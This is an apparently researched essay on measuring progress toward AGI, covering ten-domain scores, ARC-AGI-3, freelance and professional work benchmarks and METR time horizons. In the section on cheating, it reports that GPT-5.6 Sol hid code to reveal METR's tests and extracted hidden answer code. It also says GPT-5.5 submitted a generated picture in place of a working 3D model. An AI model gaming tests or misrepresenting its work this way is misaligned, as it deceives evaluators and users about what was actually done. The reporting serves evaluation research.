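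A single gap lowers the score on this measure sharply. A system that was perfect in nine domains and scored zero in the tenth would get less than 40%. The measure also depends on how it treats zeros. Fourati replaces a score of zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from collapsing, so GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% in the paper and not 0%. It would have been about 39% if Fourati had treated 1% as the smallest detectable score. In support of the measure, Fourati observes that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the share of puzzles solved and the share of human ability are different quantities.

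A deeper problem is that the strict averages all treat every domain as essential. A person deaf from birth would score close to zero on auditory processing, and so have a geometric mean close to zero, yet nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Anyone who wants the weakest domain to decide the result needs to first say which domains general intelligence requires. Memory storage has a strong claim to be one of them, much stronger than hearing does, because almost any job that lasts longer than a day depends on it.

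### Whether AI test scores share a common factor

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in another sense, which concerns how abilities correlate rather than how many someone has. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether AI models have general intelligence in this sense. He treated models like people sitting a set of exams, and collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because developers rarely run old tests on new models and nobody runs new tests on very old ones.

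His main analysis covers the 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He used principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The closer its share of the variation is to 100%, the better a single number per model predicts all five scores. The first component accounted for 90%, compared with typically 40 to 60% when people take a set of mental tests.

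Much of this is because later models are better at everything. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a trend to each benchmark over time and looked only at how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date. The common factor still explained 77%, and all ten correlations between the benchmarks were still positive. So among models of the same age, those that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at programming and science.

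The "fall" in the title is a decline in this figure. On the same five benchmarks, the common factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those from the next six months. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell further, to 64%, once models trained to reason at length arrived in late 2024. Krakauer thinks laboratories stopped following the same approach and began to specialise. But the first two groups contain seven models each and the last contains four, and he says the data can't confirm a second factor.

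Krakauer also reports that most of the remaining correlations were negative after he subtracted the common factor, and he reads this as a trade-off in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. The subtraction alone would produce most of this result. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the common factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a surplus on one test means a deficit on another. That forces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The pattern among the pairs is more interesting, because competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming.

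A common factor does not show that any particular model is general. Correlations come from differences between models, so they cannot reveal a weakness that all the models share. If none of the 39 models had been able to remember anything from the day before, they would all have scored zero on a memory test, and those scores would not have correlated with anything. The factor may also reflect what the models have in common besides ability, such as overlapping training data. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a common factor that explained about 66% of the variation in an earlier study of 591 models, which Krakauer summarises. They preferred to call it "achievement" because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

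### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the framework Google DeepMind published in March 2026, also has ten headings, but draws them more broadly from cognitive science. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Unlike the earlier test, the framework has no heading for mathematics or speed. The DeepMind team wants to measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. Leaving speed out of the earlier test would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 60%.

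Evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions and having an independent party check the results. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no total, which avoids the problem of averaging across faculties.

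According to the team, a system that scores below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the sample on each. At the 99th percentile on all ten, it can match almost anyone in the sample, though the team would want further checks before drawing conclusions. These readings depend on the lowest score, as the strict averages do, but the team allows that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, just as the deaf person does not. The comparison is easier to pass on specialist tasks than the one in *Levels of AGI*, since most people in the sample will have no training in law or programming.

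So far the framework is a plan. Its published profiles describe invented systems, and few good tests exist yet for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. When Google announced the framework, it also launched a public competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, to build the missing tests.

The DeepMind team would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and users use the whole system. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. Allowing tools can also defeat the purpose of a test, since a history quiz with web search measures searching instead of memory. At a minimum, they would give people in the comparison the same tools. Krakauer goes further and compares testing a modern model without tools to testing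 a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down.

### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

The main objection to this method is that psychologists validated these tests on people. A short test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities are correlated. Someone who earns a top mark in chemistry can almost certainly also remember yesterday's lesson and read a clock. GPT-5 shows that this inference fails for machines, since it scored full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage. A machine may also pass in a way no person would, for instance because the questions and answers were in its training data.

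Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They write that tests like Raven's matrices predict how people do on other mental tasks, but that the correlation need not hold for AI. They therefore count a good result on the matrices only as evidence of skill at that kind of reasoning, and they give the ten domains equal weight because they don't know which matter most in a machine. They also test many narrow abilities separately, which relies less on one ability implying another. To guard against memorised answers, they tell graders to rephrase questions or use similar new ones.

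This reply works if the test is a checklist. If a system can recall a story after two days, that result holds however the system works internally, and a long enough list of such results is informative without any theory of intelligence. The reply is a weaker defence of the total score. If the structure of human abilities doesn't carry over to machines, CHC gives no reason to count ten domains instead of eight or fifteen, and weighting them equally isn't neutral, because the total depends on where one draws the boundaries between them. For example, three of the ten domains concern memory, and merging them into one would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 65% with no change in its abilities.

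Some tasks on the list also have no close human equivalent. One asks for a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which a well-educated adult cannot produce unaided. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the difference but keep the task as a stand-in for imagination.

The DeepMind team treats the objection as something to investigate. They list it among the sources of uncertainty in any score and recommend testing each faculty with several tasks in different formats, so that a trick that works on one is less likely to work on all. They also say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks. They would expect a system that scores badly on planning to struggle with long projects, and one that scores badly on social cognition to struggle with complicated dealings with people. If low scores did not predict such failures, the tests would be measuring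 something different in machines than in people.

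## Testing whether a system can learn something unfamiliar

In his 2019 essay *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence. A developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough practice data or enough knowledge built in by hand, as Deep Blue's engineers did for chess. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. Suppose two players reach the same standard at a new board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. A test of skill would rate them as equals, but by Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent.

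Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests based on this idea. The foundation counts a system as AGI if it can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The ten-domain score mostly measures what a system can already do, so a system could earn many of the points through practice and still be slow to learn anything new.

### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

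*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its current test, also reports results on the two earlier ones. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and people need about 30 seconds per task. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules with several steps, and people need about five minutes per task. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%.

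AI systems now score close to the maximum on both tests. In November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's table of scores, listed OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation suspects that training on similar puzzles explains part of the rise. A developer can have a model invent and solve such puzzles, check the answers automatically and train the model on the successful reasoning, repeating the process millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the grids as plain numbers, without naming the test or saying which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still used the right colours, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Its training data had evidently included many ARC puzzles, whether or not Google intended this.

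ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. One game, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can block each other. Each game's first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To make practice less useful, the foundation published only 25 of the games and built the private ones mostly around different mechanics.

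The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. Six or more finished many of the games, but a typical person may not be able to solve all of them. A system that solves every game has therefore probably done better than most of the individual testers would have.

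### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with people. For each completed level, the paper gives this formula (with its subscripts left out):

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the AI took. The human baseline, $h$, is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level.

Suppose the typical successful player finishes a level in 20 actions, which is the baseline, and an AI takes 50, many of them spent finding out what the keys do. Then $h/a$ is 0.4, and squaring it gives a level score of 0.16, or 16%. Without the square, the score would be 40%. An AI that needs twice the baseline gets 25%. The foundation stops any run that reaches five times the baseline, mainly to save money.

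Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fourth has a weight of 4/15, so the AI's 16% adds about 4 points to its score for the game, out of a possible 27. The total score is the average over all games. The 1.15 in the formula limits the reward for beating the baseline, so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the result. (The paper's text puts the maximum for a level at 115%, though the formula as printed gives 132%. Either way, no game can score more than 100%.)

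Only actions sent to the game affect the score, so, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, the AI can reason for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. The foundation chose to count actions because they allow a direct comparison between people and machines, and it reports the monetary cost separately. GPT-6 Astra may need no more experience than a person to learn a game, but it still costs much more. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set.

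### The scores of 2026

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.37% for the best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The foundation then changed the scoring to use a baseline near the median player instead of the second-best. In the revised April paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%. A model that finished only the tutorial level of every five-level game, at human speed, would have scored 6.7%, so in most games these models were failing at the start.

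Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, about four times the previous record. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The strongest models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game functions, although the foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game.

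Other companies' models have since come close to the maximum. By late November the foundation's table showed 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The table does not label the harness and appears to mix adapter and standard-harness results. Its entry for GPT-6 matches the adapter result, while its 7.78% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol matches the standard-harness result. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives standard-harness scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2. These figures come from a small news site and need confirmation, but if they are right, no model has yet mastered the test on the standard harness.

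| Released in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own run |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 70.3%, unconfirmed | 100.00% |

The widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had done the same. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large increase.

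### What the adapter preserved

Before each move, a model usually reasons and then gives an answer. With the standard harness, only the answer carries over to the next turn. The model can include notes to itself in the answer, but it loses the reasoning behind them. Astra's notes recorded coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand that it made up for each game. With the adapter, the reasoning carries over too, in a form that outsiders cannot read. When the record grows too long, the system replaces older parts with a summary, a step called *compaction*.

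OpenAI had pressed for these features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. With the two settings enabled, the model scored 38.3% overall, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet replied that companies may not use a harness that is built for the test or contains knowledge of its format, but may use general settings available to every customer if they report the settings and the cost.

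There is a good case for treating 62.7% as the model's score. The standard harness is the same for every company, and Astra could write down whatever it needed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which the foundation published before the test came out, lists memory among the abilities the test would require, so software that handles memory for the model does part of the test for it. The foundation also says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, a criterion Astra does not meet.

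One argument for the 99.9% figure is that the human testers kept their train of thought from one move to the next. A person who forgot all their reasoning after every move, and had only a few notes to go on, would play badly too. The adapter also contains no knowledge of the games, unlike a harness that researchers at Duke University built after studying three of the public games. With the Duke harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one version of a public game but stayed at 0% on another game. Astra's improvement, by contrast, held across games that OpenAI had not seen.

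TNW notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning was set to "none", well above its 62.7% at maximum reasoning on the standard harness. TNW concludes that the software mattered more than the reasoning. That fairly describes the scores, but the software only stores and returns Astra's earlier work, so Astra itself must have discovered the rules of the games. The 99.9% score is therefore the better measure of whether Astra can learn these games, provided that "Astra" means the model together with its memory. The standard-harness score is better for comparing companies, and it shows how much Astra loses when it has to choose what to write down.

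### Whether a high score shows learning or practice

Chollet's argument about practised tasks also applies to his own test. Developers have known the format of ARC-AGI-3 since 2025, when the foundation released a preview, and they can build similar games to train on. A model can't memorise the test games, because they are kept private, but it can still become good at games of this general kind.

There is some evidence that this happened with Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes its results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles that Guanghan Ning maintains. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. On another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning says this fits training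 on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The ARC Prize team attributes the ARC-AGI-3 gains to stronger reasoning. Both explanations could be partly right, and a comparable test of Astra on unfamiliar kinds of games would help separate them.

Results from earlier tests give another reason for caution about treating a high score as a measure of general ability to learn. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, or 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. A score near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 may predict performance on the next test just as poorly.

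The early scores may also have understated how well models could learn. People see the games as pictures, while models may receive them as grids of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that scores depend mainly on perception rather than planning. The foundation disagrees, because the Duke harness let Opus 4.6 solve a game without any change in how the model received the frames. But one game is weak evidence, and a harness that runs code on the grid may itself make the grid easier to read. If perception was a large part of the problem, the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% overstates how much models improved at learning.

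The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this in September. It points out that the games have a narrow format, rules that always give the same result, and definite goals, whereas real problems are often open-ended. This fits its definition of AGI, which covers any skill a person can acquire. Failing to learn simple games would count strongly against a system, but learning them shows only that it can acquire one kind of skill. Critics could object that the foundation releases a harder test whenever machines pass the current one. It does so openly, and says the gap between AI and people is a moving target, but a series of tests with no stated end can't settle when AGI has arrived.

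### Lasting learning from experience

In the foundation's human trials, the median successful attempt at a game took about eight minutes. People need months or years to learn most of the skills they are paid for, and they keep what they learn. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this kind of learning. It scores each game separately, and the standard harness keeps notes for only one game, so an agent could solve all 55 games without becoming better prepared for the next one.

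*Continual learning* is the ability to learn a long series of tasks without losing earlier skills. Current models mostly lack it because their weights change only during training, when a program repeatedly compares the model's output with a target or a reward and adjusts the weights slightly.

Developers have several reasons to keep the weights fixed. Many customers use the same copy of the weights, so a change learned from one customer would affect the others and might reveal private information. Safety tests apply to a particular set of weights, so developers would have to repeat them if the weights kept changing. A neural network trained only on new material also tends to lose what it learned before, because the same weights store both. Researchers have known about this problem, called *catastrophic forgetting*, since the late 1980s. Mixing old material with the new reduces it, but each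 update then takes more computation.

Notes and long contexts can do much of what changing the weights would do, such as keeping a record of a customer's preferences, the layout of a codebase or a method that failed last week. A system can also keep its full history instead of a summary. The Duke harness lets a model search all its past actions by writing code, and a model using it solved all three of the public games the researchers had studied, in about as many actions as people take. Brockman's view that it doesn't matter where a system keeps its memory is reasonable for this kind of knowledge.

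Note-taking is less convincing as a form of learning for skills that are hard to put into words. Henry Molaison, who could no longer form new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953, still got better over several days at tracing a shape he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember practising. An agent that relies on notes has roughly the opposite problem. It can keep a perfect record of its practice, but it starts each time with the same underlying ability. If it misreads a certain kind of drawing, it can leave itself a note to be careful, but its ability to read drawings stays the same until someone trains the model again.

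In the 2026 results, Astra scored 54.8% at the "high" reasoning setting with its own notes, and 99.9% when its earlier reasoning carried over as well. Its notes left out a lot that it needed, even in games that people finish in minutes. Much more could be lost over weeks of work, or Astra might write better notes about ordinary work than about strange games.

To test for lasting learning, researchers could give a system a long series of related tasks and let it keep its memory between them. They would check whether it needs fewer attempts on later tasks than an identical system that starts fresh, and whether it can still do the early tasks at the end. They could adapt the foundation's games for this by grouping those that share mechanics and counting the actions the system takes in each game.

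## Testing whether a system can do people's work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which researchers could in principle measure. They would sample all paid work, weighted by pay, and give each sampled job to both the system and a competent worker. The system would meet the definition if, in jobs that make up more than half of all pay, it worked alone and people who know the job preferred its results to the worker's. Todd reads the charter more strictly. He thinks employers would have to prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, and in spring 2026 he judged that they clearly did not.

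Nobody has tested a system on the full range of people's work, which includes jobs such as nursing and bricklaying. Existing tests cover work done at a computer, usually one project or task at a time.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 real commissions, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each includes the client's brief, the files that came with it and the professional's finished work. One project was a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another was a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The professionals took 29 hours per project on average, and the median price was $200.

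An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Trained evaluators then compare their work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good. In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results of July 2026, which predate Astra: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 of the 240 projects. (An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects. As The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains, the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was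 complete.)

Better harnesses account for some of this rise. The new agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, three times as much as the other two, because its tokens cost more. If every attempt had used the full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. Actual spending was probably well below that.

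Some failures are easy to miss unless an evaluator opens the files. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 18.8%, both more than twice the rates human evaluators gave. The judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it could be used to track progress, but its absolute scores were far too high.

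The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that involve talking to the client, and work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking. They also left out work that evaluators can't inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end programming. Excluding back-end programming probably lowers the scores, since programming is one of AI's strengths, but excluding projects that involve talking to the client probably raises them.

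### Professional tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's own test, gives much more favourable results. It covers 44 occupations whose American workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. Each of the 1,320 tasks takes an expert seven hours on average.

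Other experts in the same occupation grade a subset of 220 tasks. They compare the AI's work with a professional's, both unlabelled, and say which is better. They may still be able to tell which is the AI's, since OpenAI's models tended to overuse dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Two experts agree only 71% of the time, so their verdicts depend a good deal on taste.

Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons in the original paper. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Taken literally, a 60% win rate means that GPT-5.2 Pro outperformed experts at most of these tasks seven months before Astra.

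This doesn't mean the model met the charter's definition, because the tasks are only parts of jobs. Each prompt contains all the context the model needs, which a person had to work out first. The models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less of it. The researchers also excluded tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or communication with other people. In a win rate, a narrow loss counts the same as a disastrous one, but an employer might accept many slightly worse reports and still not accept a single one that loses a client.

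OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. This gain is much weaker evidence than the original comparisons because the test is private and OpenAI, which sells the model, measured the result itself.

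### Why the scores are so far apart

In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. To explain the gap, Brand and Burnham point to the index's longer projects and to its output, which is mostly images, video and 3D models rather than text and spreadsheets. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* suggests that GDPval's detailed instructions suit AI, while real freelance briefs leave out details. This may partly explain the gap, but Brand and Burnham find that both tests supply all the information needed for the task.

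Task length doesn't explain the gap well, because in the July results an agent's success on the index doesn't fall as the human working time rises. Agents take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The type of output probably explains most of the gap. If so, the average over all computer work depends heavily on how much of that work is visual, and neither test was built to measure that share.

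Brand and Burnham expect that even systems with very high scores would change jobs more than eliminate them. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. A system that depends on people for this work is useful, but it does not meet the charter's requirement of being "highly autonomous".

### Operating a computer

Computer-use tests examine whether a system can move between programs, as most office work requires. AGI Society lists OpenAI's figures for Astra as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The original OSWorld, from 2024, gives an agent a desktop computer and a task such as editing a spreadsheet, then uses a script to check whether the files and settings are correct. People completed about 72% of those tasks, but Astra's score is for the newer version, so the similar figures don't show that it has matched human performance.

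Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, made AutomationBench and also ran the test on Astra. The previous record on the test was below 40%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 28.8%, according to an announcement that eChai Ventures reproduces. Astra's lead is large, but it still failed more than half of the test. Tests like these also start from a task that somebody has already chosen, so they don't measure whether a system can decide what needs doing or notice when a request is a mistake.

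### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asks how long a task an agent can handle, mostly in software. Skilled people first do each task while METR records their time. The agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the *50% time horizon*. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%.

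AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, opens with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. People often misread the figure as the time the model spends working, but the model may finish these tasks much faster than a person.

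*METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. In spring 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks used for the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Once a model passes nearly all of them, the tasks are too short to show where it would fail half the time.

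Longer tasks would fix this, but someone has to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

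This limits how far a horizon applies to work in general. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people read a chart of software tasks as a forecast for all knowledge workers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which makes training easier. A horizon is also hard to apply to the Remote Labor Index, where success doesn't fall as tasks get longer, so the curve has no meaningful 50% point.

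### When a model cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a horizon can depend on one decision by the testers. In June, METR (2026) reported catching this model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would run on its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

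Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when these attempts were counted as failures and over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, when they were counted as successes. The second figure is so much higher because it credits Sol with passing enough of the longest tasks that the success curve barely declined across the task lengths METR had tested, so METR had to extrapolate to find the 50% point.

For someone who wants the work done, 11.3 hours is the more useful figure, because a program that only appears to pass its tests is worthless. It could still understate what Sol can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The higher figure measures Sol's success at getting past METR's checks, whether it solved the tasks or cheated.

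### From half the time to most of the time

A worker who fails half the time would not last long in most jobs, so the 80% horizon is closer to what employers need. A simple model shows how the two might be related. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, however long the task. Its chance of finishing then halves with each additional 50% horizon:

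$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the agent would succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of up to $12 \times \log_2(1/0.8)$, or about 3.9 hours. An 80-hour project is 6.7 times as long as the horizon, so the agent's chance of completing it would be $2^{-6.7}$, or about 1%. The agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant failure rate would predict. The forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A constant failure rate would have given an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. For Mythos Preview, it would give at least 5.2 hours, but METR's chart shows about 4 hours.

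So the real curve is flatter. Agents fail more often than expected on short tasks and should therefore do better than expected on long ones. The table uses the shape of GPT-5's curve with the same 12-hour horizon.

| | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, as steep as GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Chance of finishing an 80-hour project | 1% | 18% |

The two versions agree at 12 hours but differ almost twentyfold at 80. One reason for the flatter curve may be that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI, so it fails some short tasks and completes some long ones. Agents can also notice and correct their own mistakes, which the constant-rate model doesn't account for. Neither figure is reliable for 80-hour projects until agents have been tested on enough of them. But even an 18% success rate is far too low for an employer who wants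 to hand over two weeks of work and not check it.

### Test scores and actual use

Data from inside AI companies suggest that METR's time horizons overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released on how often AI completes their researchers' tasks. He finds 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, compared with four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's chart.

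Some of this gap comes from how people measure time. METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, so a four-hour task on METR's scale could take 24 minutes at OpenAI. The 16-minute figure also includes Naam's own upward adjustment for vague requests and broken tools. The remaining gap is therefore fairly small for OpenAI and larger for Google. But vague requests are part of most jobs, so removing them makes AI look more capable than an employer would find it.

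Speeding up one part of a job also may not produce much more of the finished product. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time needed to release a program, and deciding what to build, checking the code and dealing with users take the rest. If AI makes writing code ten times faster, the whole job takes 73% as long as before, so the team can release about 37% more programs. A system that does part of the job very well can therefore be expected to increase the amount of code much more than the number of releases.

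Freelance markets should show the effects of AI early, because a client can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang that follows about 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. Freelancers' qualifications and ratings also became less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while their hourly rates became more useful. Clients in these categories seem to care less about expertise than they did, but most still hire people.

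Demand can also shift instead of disappearing. *Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours of work. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, which does not rule out a fall in demand in other categories.

### Whether slow adoption counts against capability

If AI outperformed people at most paid work, employers would have a strong financial reason to use it, and they wouldn't need new factories for an AI that works through a computer. On this view, the fact that most people still have their jobs is good evidence that AI can't do them. Actual use also tests what benchmarks leave out, such as dealing with clients who change their minds.

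Patwardhan and colleagues give the usual reply that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread because laws, habits and procedures had to change. Adoption figures also cover only past use. The Upwork data end in March 2026, before Fable 5 and Astra, so they can't show what either model can do.

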